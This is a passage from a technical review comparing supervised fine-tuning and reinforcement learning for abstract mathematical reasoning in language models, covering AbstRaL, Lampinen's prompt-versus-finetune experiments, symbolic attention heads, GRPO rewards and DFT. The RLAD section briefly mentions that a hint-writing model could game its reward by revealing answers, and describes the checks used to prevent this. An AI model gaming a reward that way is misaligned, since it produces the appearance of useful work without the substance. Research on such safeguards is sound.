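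Training on ordinary traces made the model better at GSM8K but worse at SVAMP and MAWPS, while training on abstract chains made it better at all three. The fairest comparison with ordinary traces is the row without the solver, where a second fine-tuned model worked out the equations. There, the two methods are level on GSM8K, but abstract chains are ahead by 4.6 points on SVAMP and 4.0 on MAWPS. If we treat the scores as independent samples, these gaps are about two and three standard errors, respectively.

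Five experts also read answers to 200 GSM8K problems without knowing which method had produced them. They found reasoning errors, as opposed to arithmetic errors, in 70.3% of the answers after prompting, 67.8% after SFT on ordinary traces and 60.4% after SFT on abstract chains. The gain from abstract chains over ordinary traces was 0.3 points on problems with one or two steps and 6.7 points on problems with four.

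The results were similar in a second domain. Gao and colleagues trained the model on HotpotQA questions that require looking up two Wikipedia articles, using traces with placeholders for the search results. It then answered 38.7% of questions correctly on NaturalQuestions, a different dataset. The prompted model answered 30.9% correctly, and SFT on ordinary traces lowered that to 25.4%. Part of the gain comes from access to a search engine, since a fine-tuned version of Toolformer, an earlier tool-using method, had similar access and reached 33.0%.

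These results count against the idea that the next-token loss makes a model dependent on its training stories, but there was probably little opportunity to memorise those stories. The best version of the 7B model came after 240 training steps of eight problems each, or 1,920 problems. That is less than a third of the training set, so if problems were sampled without replacement, the model had seen each story at most once. The SFT stage in *AbstRaL*, by contrast, goes through its traces twice.

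The last two rows of the table show how much transfer depended on the training data. Without the single-step problems, SFT on abstract chains did worse than prompting on SVAMP and MAWPS, even with the solver. Nearly all GSM8K solutions have at least two steps, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the models became biased towards multi-step reasoning. A model could achieve a low loss on such data by always writing a second formula, but this fails on problems that need only one. Adding 677 short problems largely removed the bias without changing the loss function. Leaving out the single-step problems lowered SVAMP scores by 11.6 points with ordinary traces and 9.8 points with abstract chains.

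Fine-tuning on the ordinary traces harmed transfer only in the 7B chat model. In the base Llama-2-7B, it raised SVAMP accuracy from 38.4% to 48.2%, and abstract chains added another 3.5 points. In Llama-2-Chat-70B, the advantage of abstract chains over prompting shrank to about 3 points on SVAMP and 4 on MAWPS.

Training on chains of abstraction looks weak on newer models. *AbstRaL* (Gao et al.) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 69.7% of the varied GSM-Symbolic problems after this training, 18 points below prompting. On the original GSM8K test problems, its score fell from 91.8% to 78.1%. The training also no longer brings a clear gain on other datasets. The 0.5B model dropped from 56.0% to 39.8% on SVAMP and from 88.1% to 60.1% on MAWPS, while the 7B model stayed within half a point of its starting scores of 93.5% and 98.5%.

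Whether SFT on abstract chains helps or harms a model seems to depend on what the model could already do. Llama-2-Chat-7B could solve only a quarter of GSM8K problems, so it had much to learn from a few thousand worked solutions. The Qwen models had already been trained extensively on mathematics, including GSM8K, and the new notation could have interfered with methods that worked.

### The same information in the prompt and in training

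Comparing eight examples in a prompt with thousands in training varies the amount of information as well as the way the model learns. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) matched the information by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash a whole set of documents either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. For the largest sets, however, the prompt held only one document in eight. They then asked the model about things that followed from the documents, and scored it on which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability.

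The best-known test concerns reversals. The training set has 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description. In the test, the model sees the description and must pick the correct name from four options. It was almost always right when the training documents were in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning.

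The fine-tuned model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four names because it always preferred the names of other celebrities, which had come *after* a description during training. It had learned which names tend to appear in that position, and this overrode the content of the description. This is among the clearest cases in this area of SFT teaching a pattern in the text instead of the relation behind it.

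In the syllogism test, the model saw 69 pairs of statements with invented words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." For this pair, it had to choose among six statements about troff and yomp, and the correct choice was that all troff are yomp. The model scored somewhat above chance after fine-tuning and much higher with the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model benefited from loose association, which gives the right answer for some syllogisms. If "some" replaces "all", the same association often leads to an invalid conclusion.

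The advantage of the prompt was not universal:

- With a hundred comparisons between invented things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), it was smaller. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the model much worse at using the prompt.
- In a larger body of facts about 110 categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Other facts in the data pointed to the same conclusion.
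- When the training data gave only one fact about a category, its parent category, the prompt hardly helped.
- A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the prompt than after fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms.

They also ran a preliminary test of a *procedure*, which is closer to abstract traces. They invented "derivatoids", a set of rules that transform mathematical expressions much as differentiation does, but with different results. For instance, bˣ becomes xᵇ, and the transform of a sum is the difference of the transforms. With few examples, the model did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, while fine-tuning steadily improved with more data. Fine-tuned models also did about as well on new combinations of rules as on those in the training set, so in this case SFT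 taught something general.

### Repairing the training data with the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues used the model's ability to reason about text in its prompt to improve fine-tuning. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse single sentences. They also put the whole training set in the prompt and asked what followed from each document combined with the others. Then they added these inferences to the training data and fine-tuned as before.

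This brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to the level reached with prompting, and on many other tests accuracy was higher than with prompting. The loss function stayed the same. The added facts all followed from the original documents, but the fine-tuned model could use them only once the text stated them explicitly.

Splitting documents into separate sentences also improved training on the enlarged data. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that a model learns little from a sentence when the preceding text already makes it predictable. The same effect might make the abstract traces in *AbstRaL* less useful, because the model can copy each sub-question the second time it appears.

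In the derivatoid test, each answer came with a short remark naming the types of expression involved. The remark helped a model with eight training examples, but only when it came before the answer. This suggests that the model used the remark as a working step, and it fits the poor results of models that wrote bare formulas without the story.

### Why both findings can hold

These results are compatible with premise 5, even though the prompt usually beats fine-tuning, because the two concern different kinds of learning. Gemini could already reverse a statement, but the celebrities were new to it. In an abstract word problem, the question supplies every fact, and the model has to learn a new way of writing the solution. A model can be good at drawing conclusions from facts in its prompt and still be poor at copying an unfamiliar notation from eight examples.

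The amount of data also differs. Prompting may work better than training on the same number of examples but worse than training on 6,386 traces, especially if its benefit levels off early, as it did with derivatoids. *AbstRaL* mostly studies small models, the kind for which Lampinen and colleagues found prompting least reliable.

So premise 5 is plausible for a 0.5B model and doubtful for a strong one. The matched experiments do support a weaker version of premise 3, that fine-tuning can leave a model unable to use information it would have used correctly if it had been in the prompt.

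### How a model handles symbols in the prompt

Researchers have begun to find the parts of a model that deal with abstract symbols. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B a simple task. Each prompt shows two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of arbitrary words, then the start of a third. After "cup, tree, cup", "road, lamp, road" and "fish, door", for example, the next word should be "fish". The model was right 95% of the time, although the words themselves gave no clue.

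They traced this to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words in an example and mark each one by its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the roles in the examples to predict the role that comes next.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the current example.

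In the main test, Yang and colleagues copied internal activations from one prompt into another. The two prompts had the same word in a given position, but it played the role of A in one and B in the other. Copying shifted the model's prediction towards the answer for the other role, which should not happen if the heads encode only the word. Switching off the heads with the strongest effects soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas nearly all of the other heads from the same layers had to be switched off to do the same.

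The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on its subject matter. This leftover information could also let the words of a story skew a formula, and it is present in a pretrained model before any fine-tuning on abstract traces.

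Word problems are more complicated than ABA patterns, but there is some evidence that models also solve them in separate stages. Cheng and colleagues copied activations between problems and found that models first represent the expression and then compute its value, and that the representation can be transferred to another problem.

### When training produces such a mechanism

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To test whether a model used roles, they took the average activation at the position that distinguishes the two patterns and swapped the ABA average for the ABB one, without changing any words. A model that relies on roles should then give the answer for the other pattern, and the "flip rate" is how often this happens.

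One experiment varied how closely words were tied to roles, from every word being able to appear as A or B to half the words appearing only as A during training and half only as B. With fixed roles, a model could succeed by remembering each word's role. All the models scored close to 100% on new prompts of the kind they had trained on, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero as the words became tied to roles. When the test reversed the roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while models with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded, presumably because remembering every word's role was no longer the easier solution.

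Ordinary accuracy could not reveal the difference between these models, and the "older than" shortcut could stay hidden in the same way.

The *AbstRaL* notation may contain a tie of this sort. It numbers the symbols in order of appearance, so in0 is always the first number in the question. In many simple problems that number is the starting amount, and the first formula begins with it, as it does for Li's age and Natalia's clips. A model could learn to begin with in0 and in1 by default, which would be wrong for the problem about eggs and trays, where the first step is in0 × in2. Assigning the symbols at random in each training example, so that the first number might be in5, would remove the cue. Random move names largely fixed the failure in Sokoban in a similar way.

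*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained small four-layer models on sequences of up to 200 equations, such as "dc = c", whose letters stand for elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set, according to fixed rules. The study randomly reassigned the letters' meanings for every sequence, so a model could not memorize them. From "dc = c", a model can infer that d leaves other elements unchanged, so dp = p.

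The models became almost perfect, even on groups that were not in the training data. They learned to copy earlier equations, recognise an element like d, and rule out impossible answers. They were weaker at chaining several equations together, with about 60% accuracy. They were trained with ordinary next-token prediction, which evidently does not prevent a model from learning to reason with symbols.

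About 80% of the training equations could be solved by copying, directly or with the two letters swapped. At first, the models could do little besides copy. Later, their accuracy on the remaining equations rose abruptly. In the star graphs of Bachmann and Nagarajan, the easy tokens kept models from ever learning the hard one. The easy equations did not prevent learning here, perhaps because the hard equations were of several kinds and some needed only a single inference.

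Both studies used small models trained from scratch. Li and Webb add that their models developed only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama3-70B, and applied the rule to new words differently than Llama3-70B does.

### Whether fine-tuning uses the same mechanisms

A pretrained model that handles symbols well in a prompt could use the same internal mechanisms after fine-tuning, or fine-tuning could teach it a separate way to produce the answers. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) gave models the same examples either in the prompt or as training data and compared their internal activations. The activations were fairly similar in the first and last layers but diverged in the middle ones, where Yang and colleagues found the symbolic induction heads, though the tasks were different.

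They then trained models to reproduce the activations that the examples had caused, but without any examples in the prompt. This step, called IA2, can be used alone or before ordinary SFT. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base with only four GSM8K examples, averaged over several choices of examples.

| | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 56.4 | 45.4 |
| Four examples in the prompt | 76.4 | 68.4 |
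| SFT on the four examples | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| IA2 only | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| IA2, then SFT | 73.6 | 68.8 |

SFT did worse than prompting on both test sets. Running IA2 before SFT recovered about half of the difference on GSM8K and all of it on GSM-Symbolic. With eight examples, the gap between plain SFT and prompting on GSM8K shrank from 5.5 points to 3.7. The SFT model's score fell 6.4 points from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic, compared with 8.0 for the prompted model, so SFT did not make the model more fragile.

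Mishra and colleagues also compared how SFT and IA2 changed the weights. They found that the two sets of changes had almost no directions in common, and concluded that SFT alone practically cannot reach the changes that IA2 makes. This conclusion goes further than the measurement supports, because each change occupied only eight dimensions in a space of many hundreds or thousands, where even two random changes would hardly overlap. The overlap of 39% between IA2 alone and IA2 followed by SFT is also unsurprising, since the second model starts from the first.

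The examples in this experiment were ordinary solutions with numbers, and there were only four, far fewer than in any practical fine-tuning set. One could test whether SFT on abstract traces bypasses the symbol mechanisms by applying the activation swap to the fine-tuned models from *AbstRaL*. The swap would copy the activations for the roles between two questions with the same symbols, one that asks for the older person's age and one that asks for the younger's. If the model represents the roles, its formula should change from addition to subtraction. If it relies on a phrase such as "older than", which both questions contain, the formula should stay the same.

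## What changes when the training objective changes

If the next-token loss keeps a model from learning a general strategy, a different objective should do better on the same problems. Gao and colleagues argue this from experiments in which RL scores far higher than SFT alone. But RL also changes the texts the model learns from, and in most experiments it involves much more training. Judging the loss requires separating its effect from these two.

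### From the SFT gradient to the policy gradient

Let r(y) be the reward for an answer y to a question x. RL adjusts the weights θ to raise the average reward over the answers that the model itself would write:

J(θ) = Σ_y p(y | x; θ) r(y)

Only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, we can replace ∇p with p ∇log p:

∇J(θ) = Σ_y p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x) = E_{y∼p}[r(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

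This is the policy gradient, where "policy" is the RL term for the model that chooses what to do. Training estimates the average from a few sampled answers. SFT instead follows ∇log p(y* | x), where y* is the training answer.

| | SFT | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The given training answer | Answers that the model has just written |
| Weight of each token | 1 | The reward of the whole answer, usually minus an average |
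| Context for each token | The correct earlier tokens | The model's own earlier tokens, right or wrong |

Most of the credit that RL gives to wording cancels out over many samples, even though the word "So" gets the same weight as the plus sign within one sampled answer. Suppose again that the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "So", 0.3 to "Therefore" and 0.2 to "Thus", and that the right formula follows equally often in each case. The logit of "Therefore" rises when the model samples that word and falls when it samples another, and the average change is zero.

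At the operator, the changes from RL do not cancel. If the model gives plus a probability of 0.6, minus 0.3 and times 0.1, and only plus earns a reward of 1, the average RL push is +0.24 on plus, −0.18 on minus and −0.06 on times. SFT pushes in the same directions, with +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The RL push is 0.6 times as strong, where 0.6 is the probability the model already gave to the right operator.

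Both objectives therefore teach the operator, but only SFT also teaches the model to prefer "So". This is the strongest argument for Gao and colleagues' diagnosis, but it does not show that learning "So" does any harm.

### Two rewards that ignore the story

Gao and colleagues score only the formulas that their script extracts from an answer. A correctness reward gives 2.5 if the formulas lead to the right number and 0 otherwise. A closeness reward gives up to 1.5 for similarity to the reference formulas:

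r = 1.5 × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer list)

The edit distance between two lists of symbols is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. In the problem about Li and Jung, the reference `in0+in1=out0` has five symbols. The wrong formula `in0-in1=out0` differs in one symbol, so its closeness reward is 1.5 × (1 − 1/5) = 1.2. It gives 10 for Jung instead of 14, so its correctness reward is 0.

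The RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is the weight of every token in that answer. Gao and colleagues sample 16 answers per question, but four are enough to show the calculation:

| Formula in the answer | Correctness | Closeness | Total | Advantage |
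|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<<in0+in1=out0>>` | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | +1.14 |
| `<<in1+in0=out0>>` | 2.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 | +0.77 |
| `<<in0-in1=out0>>` | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.59 |
| No formula in brackets | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |

The mean here is 2.15 and the standard deviation is 1.62. Training makes the two answers with a plus sign more likely and the other two less likely. If the other three answers had all lacked a readable formula, the one with the minus sign would have had an advantage of +1.73, and training would have reinforced it. So early in training with the closeness reward, the model can learn to write readable formulas before it learns to get the arithmetic right.

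Neither reward depends on the wording. An answer that called Jung by the wrong name throughout would still earn 4.0 if its formula were right. But the closeness reward, like SFT, still penalizes differences from a single reference to some extent. The second answer loses 0.6 for swapping in0 and in1, even though the swap is harmless.

The wording is also somewhat constrained, because Gao and colleagues penalize the model for moving away from the SFT model, which learned its wording from the next-token loss.

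### How much each part adds

In one run, Gao and colleagues dropped the closeness reward and kept the correctness reward. In another, they applied the same SFT and GRPO to ordinary worked solutions with numbers, using only the correctness reward. The table shows the percentage of GSM-Symbolic problems that their smallest model and their strongest model solved.

| | 0.5B: original | 0.5B: new names and numbers | 7B: original | 7B: new names and numbers |
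|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 38.0 | 34.0 | 95.0 | 87.7 |
| Ordinary traces: SFT, then RL for correctness | 35.0 | 32.3 | 96.0 | 88.1 |
| Abstract traces: SFT only | 36.0 | 29.6 | 82.0 | 78.5 |
| Abstract traces: SFT, then RL for correctness | 39.0 | 37.6 | 87.0 | 83.2 |
| Abstract traces: SFT, then RL with both rewards | 44.0 | 44.6 | 91.0 | 90.2 |

On the altered problems, RL for correctness alone improves on SFT by 8.0 points for the 0.5B model and 4.7 points for the 7B model. Adding the closeness reward raises these gains to 15.0 and 11.7 points. One reason may be that when all 16 answers to a question are wrong, the correctness reward gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them, while the closeness reward can still rank them.

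About half of the gain therefore depends on comparing the model's formulas with a reference solution. SFT also makes this comparison, so the contrast between the two objectives is less sharp.

Gao and colleagues are only partly right that their models do worse without the closeness reward than with prompting. On GSM-Symbolic, the 7B model does worse and the 0.5B model does better, as the table shows. On GSM-Plus, both models do worse on original and rephrased problems but better on problems with changed numbers or a distractor.

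RL on ordinary traces did not make the models robust. The 7B model's accuracy fell by 8.2% when names and numbers changed, slightly more than with prompting (7.7%). The 0.5B model solved 15.2% of the GSM-Plus problems with a distractor, compared with 22.7% when prompted. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, this training lowered the 0.5B model's score from 30.0% to 19.2%, while the full abstract method raised it to 34.7%. The change of objective alone therefore cannot explain the full method's benefit.

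The second and fourth rows of the table use the same algorithm and reward, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the traces. Abstract traces give the 0.5B model higher scores on both sets. They give the 7B model lower scores but a smaller drop, 4.3% instead of 8.2%. Part of that difference comes from arithmetic, which the equation solver does for the abstractly trained model.

### More training and a head start

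The SFT stage went through the 6,386 traces twice, which took less than an hour on four GPUs. The RL stage went through the problems eight times, generating 16 new answers per problem each time, and took three to five days on eight GPUs. In total, the models trained on about 12,800 answers during SFT and generated about 817,000 during RL. RL also made about eight times as many weight updates, but at a tenth of the learning rate.

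Gao and colleagues measure what RL adds to a short SFT stage. They report no SFT run with a comparable budget, so their results don't show what training with the next-token loss would have achieved on the same budget.

RL also started from the fine-tuned model, so the experiment compares SFT followed by RL with SFT alone and doesn't test RL as a replacement for SFT. This matters because RL can only reinforce answers that the model already writes sometimes, so a model that never used the double angle brackets would not be rewarded for using them.

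Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, tried skipping the first stage, a warm-up with the next-token loss, in an even stranger notation. Before answering, their models write up to 128 tokens, drawn from 64 new tokens that initially have no meaning. Qwen3-8B solved 82.4% of 500 competition problems before training and 82.0% after RL alone. The warm-up raised accuracy to 88.0%, and RL after the warm-up raised it to 90.8%. On a harder set of science questions, RL alone lowered accuracy from 44.9% to 41.9%, while the warm-up followed by RL raised it to 50.5%.

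Symbols such as in0 are easier to learn because they use familiar characters and keep one meaning throughout a problem. Even so, the result makes it likely that SFT contributes something RL needs. On the competition problems, the warm-up accounted for two thirds of the total gain.

### The same tasks under both objectives

A better-matched comparison comes from abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some observations. In one problem, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained models on a pool of 2,400 such tasks and tested them on 11 sets of other tasks, including medical diagnosis and debugging.

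For two of the models, SFT and GRPO used the same pool, answer format and fine-tuning configuration. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the 11 test sets, in percentage points.

| | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| GRPO, correctness reward | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| GRPO, correctness and two process rewards | +8.15 | +7.31 |
| GRPO, correctness reward, general reasoning problems | −0.80 | −1.73 |

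A larger model assigns the process rewards based on whether the reasoning accounts for the evidence and argues from the evidence to the explanation. These rewards are somewhat like the closeness reward of Gao and colleagues because they can distinguish between answers that are equally right or equally wrong.

RL (GRPO) with the correctness reward clearly beats SFT here, as we would expect from premise 6, but its lead is uneven. For the 7B model, more than half of the lead comes from one set of murder mysteries, where RL scored 56.4% and SFT 29.6%. The lead averages only 1.9 points over the other ten sets. The two methods also used different text, since SFT imitated synthetic explanations while RL used the model's own.

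In the last row, Salimi and colleagues kept the RL objective but replaced the abductive tasks with general reasoning problems. Both models scored lower than before training, and slightly lower than the SFT models. Whether RL transferred to new tasks therefore depended on the training tasks.

### Rewarding an abstraction for its usefulness

Gao and colleagues need a reference formula to judge an abstraction, whereas Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, judge it by how well it helps a model solve a problem. Their abstractions are hints in ordinary language, such as a useful technique, a lemma or a warning about a common mistake. One model writes the hint and another tries to solve the problem with it. The hint's reward is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed.

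The hint writer could exploit this reward by giving away the answer, since that is the most useful hint. Qu and colleagues tell it not to, and another model checks whether the hint reveals the answer. The solver could also learn to ignore the hints, so the researchers mix in problems without a hint, on which the solver gets no reward even for a correct answer.

The solver, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 33.75% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. After ordinary RL without hints, it reached 37.92%. After training with hints, it reached 42.45% when given a hint and 38.04% when given none. The hints also raised the score of o4-mini, a much stronger model that had played no part in the RL, from 80.38% to 85.83%.

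RLAD supports rewarding an abstraction for what it contributes to a solution, whatever its wording. But it is weak evidence against the next-token loss, because the model that writes the hints was trained only with that loss. It began with SFT on hints written by o4-mini. Full RL was too expensive for the later stage, so Qu and colleagues had the model write hints, selected some by reward, and fine-tuned it on those. The reward determined which hints the model learned from, but the loss still covered every token in them.

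### Reweighting the next-token loss

Some methods keep the given training answers and change only the weight of each token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by rewriting the SFT gradient as if it came from the model's own answers:

∇log p(y* | x) = E_{y∼p}[(1[y = y*] / p(y | x)) ∇log p(y | x)]

SFT can be written as RL with a reward of 1 for reproducing the training answer exactly and 0 for anything else, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the probability that the model would write that answer. If the model would write it once in a thousand attempts, the factor is 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that such large factors make the gradient unstable and lead to overfitting.

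The equation is correct, but it doesn't establish the instability. If a model samples an answer once in a thousand attempts and that answer gets a weight of 1,000, its average weight per attempt is 1. SFT never draws these samples, and the gradient of its loss with respect to a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives that token. This resembles RL, which in the operator example multiplied the SFT push by the probability of the right operator. DFT does this for every token, including those in the story. A word with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of about 0.05 instead of 0.95, so the model hardly learns surprising wording. A word with a probability of 0.5 still gets a push of 0.25, about the same as an operator with a probability of 0.6.

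Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 mathematics problems and, in separate runs, on correct answers the model had written itself. We can therefore compare the effect of changing the loss with the effect of changing the training text. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 15.92%.

| Training text | Next-token loss | DFT |
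|---|---|---|
| Given solutions | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| The model's own correct answers | 23.97 | 35.43 |

GRPO reached 32.00% on the same benchmarks. Training on the model's own solutions instead of the given ones raised accuracy by 6 points under the ordinary loss, while changing the loss raised it by 11 to 14 points. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 21.25% to 23.62% with SFT on the given solutions and to 37.15% with DFT.

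After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". This is the best evidence so far that learning the exact wording of solutions can get in the way of solving problems. There are three reasons for caution:

- The derivation concerns the probability of a whole answer, but weighting by that probability left the 1.5B model at 15.75%, slightly below where it started. Only the weighting of individual tokens worked, and the theory does not explain why.
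- The models answered with random sampling at a temperature of 1, which means that they often chose less likely tokens. A method that concentrates probability on the model's favourite tokens will do better in such a test even if the model has learned no new strategy. Gao and colleagues always take the most probable token, so this benefit would not carry over.
- DFT failed where the model lacked knowledge. On factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, and DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

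The last result bears on shortcuts. Suppose a model is 95% sure that "older than" calls for addition, and a training problem requires subtraction. SFT pushes the minus sign up by 0.95, but DFT pushes it up by only about 0.05, so DFT makes little use of the example that could correct the shortcut. GRPO is less vulnerable because the model has a 56% chance of trying the minus sign at least once in 16 attempts. If it tries the minus sign once and only that answer is right, the correctness reward gives the answer an advantage of about 3.9.

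Two papers from 2026 found the same tendency in DFT. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* reports that DFT's target shifts as the model changes and increasingly concentrates on outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. *PriFT* repeated one analysis with both SFT and DFT and found that DFT moved the model further from its pretrained state. DFT pushed the probabilities of likely tokens towards 1 and lowered those of unlikely tokens. Both papers propose computing the token weights in the loss from a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model being trained.

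*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) groups DFT with ProFit, Liu and colleagues' method, which leaves improbable tokens out of the loss. Both methods multiply each token's loss by a non-negative weight. The paper's objection to ordinary SFT is that tokens the model assigns low probability include both useful new patterns and unreliable ones. A weight based only on probability cannot separate the two.

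Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, limit how much training changes the model by borrowing a rule from RL. Roughly speaking, the rule stops an update from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by a set proportion. They report that their method matches SFT on the kind of task used in training, does better on other kinds, and stays stable in long runs. Lin and colleagues consider such changes to the loss unnecessary, because ordinary SFT generalised well in their experiments once the prompts varied and the answers contained reasoning.

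### Learning from a teacher's view of one's own text

On-policy distillation is another way to combine the two approaches. The model being trained, the student, writes its own answer, as in RL. A stronger model, the teacher, then computes token probabilities at each position of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Lambert (2026) treats on-policy distillation as a core method in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* describes it as a common stage after SFT and RL.

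On-policy distillation is useful for studying abstract traces because it trains the student on its own text while still giving credit for matching the teacher's wording. If the student wrongly writes that Li is older than Jung, the teacher's predictions can train it to continue after that mistake, a situation that never arises under teacher forcing. The student also still learns whether the teacher is more likely to write "So" or "Therefore".

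If this method produced faithful abstractions, credit for the story could hardly be what prevents them. Teacher forcing, or the fixed answers that SFT imitates, would be a more likely cause. Gao and colleagues do not include a run with this method.

### Staying close to the original model

A rival explanation of RL's advantage is that RL changes the model less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and RL, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill and barely changed performance on those benchmarks. SFT achieved similar gains only with much larger losses on them.

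The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

RL tends to keep this divergence small because it starts from what the model already writes. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to one correct answer, 0.1 to another correct answer with different wording, and 0.6 to wrong answers. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the others, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence from the new distribution to the old is then 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a distribution with only correct answers. If SFT instead trains the model to write only the second answer, the model is also always right, but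 the divergence is 2.30 nats because the model no longer uses the wording that was originally more likely.

The image experiment has the same structure. A small network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. SFT made it forget more of an earlier task than RL did when the correct labels were chosen arbitrarily, but less than RL when they were the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output. Both SFT runs used the same objective and differed only in which correct answers they trained on.

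Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL's advantage comes from learning to avoid wrong answers. On the science questions, they had the model write answers, discarded the wrong ones, and trained it on the rest with the next-token loss. This behaved much like GRPO. A method that used wrong answers but trained on text from another source behaved like SFT. So the source of the text mattered more than negative feedback, and the next-token loss worked well on text the model had written itself.

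This explanation fits one of Gao and colleagues' results better than their own explanation does. On unaltered GSM-Plus problems, the 7B model did worse after SFT on abstract traces than with prompting, as if the training had disturbed a skill it already had. Another model wrote many of the words in those traces, and learning to reproduce them would move the 7B model away from its own way of solving problems.

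Distance from the original model explains the recovery after RL less well. RL began after SFT had already moved the model, and the penalty in GRPO held it close to the fine-tuned version, not the original. This would prevent further damage but would not by itself undo any earlier damage. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured the loss of unrelated skills, whereas the claim about abstract traces concerns new versions of the trained task. DFT did much better than SFT on mathematics even though it moved further from the pretrained model in the *PriFT* analysis, so distance cannot be all that matters.

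One experiment could show whether transfer fails because the model imitates text it didn't write or because SFT gives credit for wording. The SFT-only model would write many abstract answers to the training problems, and the script would keep those with correct formulas. Ordinary SFT on these answers would still give credit for every word of the story, but the words would be the model's own. If the model then wrote faithful formulas for new problems, the first explanation would be right.

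This kind of training has had mixed results with ordinary solutions. It nearly matched GRPO on science questions in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, who drew new answers throughout training. It achieved half of GRPO's gain in experiments by Wu and colleagues, who drew answers only once. In the *Logic-RL* experiment, training on only the shortest correct answers to Knights and Knaves puzzles barely improved accuracy on new puzzles.

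## What changes when the data, the training length or the model changes

In several experiments, SFT transferred much better when researchers kept the next-token loss but used more varied data, longer training or a more capable model. In one comparison it did as well as RL. These results are evidence against the loss as the cause of the failure, since a failure caused by the loss should persist while the loss stays the same.

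### How much variety a model needs

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) examines a basic version of the question: when a transformer trained on particular examples learns the relation behind them. Nearly all current language models are transformers.

Each example in its template tasks is made by filling the blanks in a template. In "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?", which has the label 5, the blanks α, β and γ might become Alice, Bob and oranges, or Rob, Ada and apples. The test uses symbols that never occurred in training, so a model can succeed by recognising the template but not by memorising which names go with which label.

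The main theorem states that a wide enough transformer learns any such task, given enough examples with enough variety. For a test string x from template z, the error satisfies

|f(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here f(x) is the model's output, f*(z) is the template's correct label, n is the number of training examples, and C is a constant that depends on the task. For large n, the bound holds with probability about 1 − δ. The variety ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that a given token fills one of the open places in any template.

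More examples shrink the first term but not the second. Suppose a template has two open places, filled at random from 100 names. Any one name then appears in 2% of the examples, so ρ is 50 and √(1/ρ) is 0.14. With 10,000 names, √(1/ρ) would be 0.014. If one name appeared in half of the examples, ρ could not exceed 2, however many examples there were.

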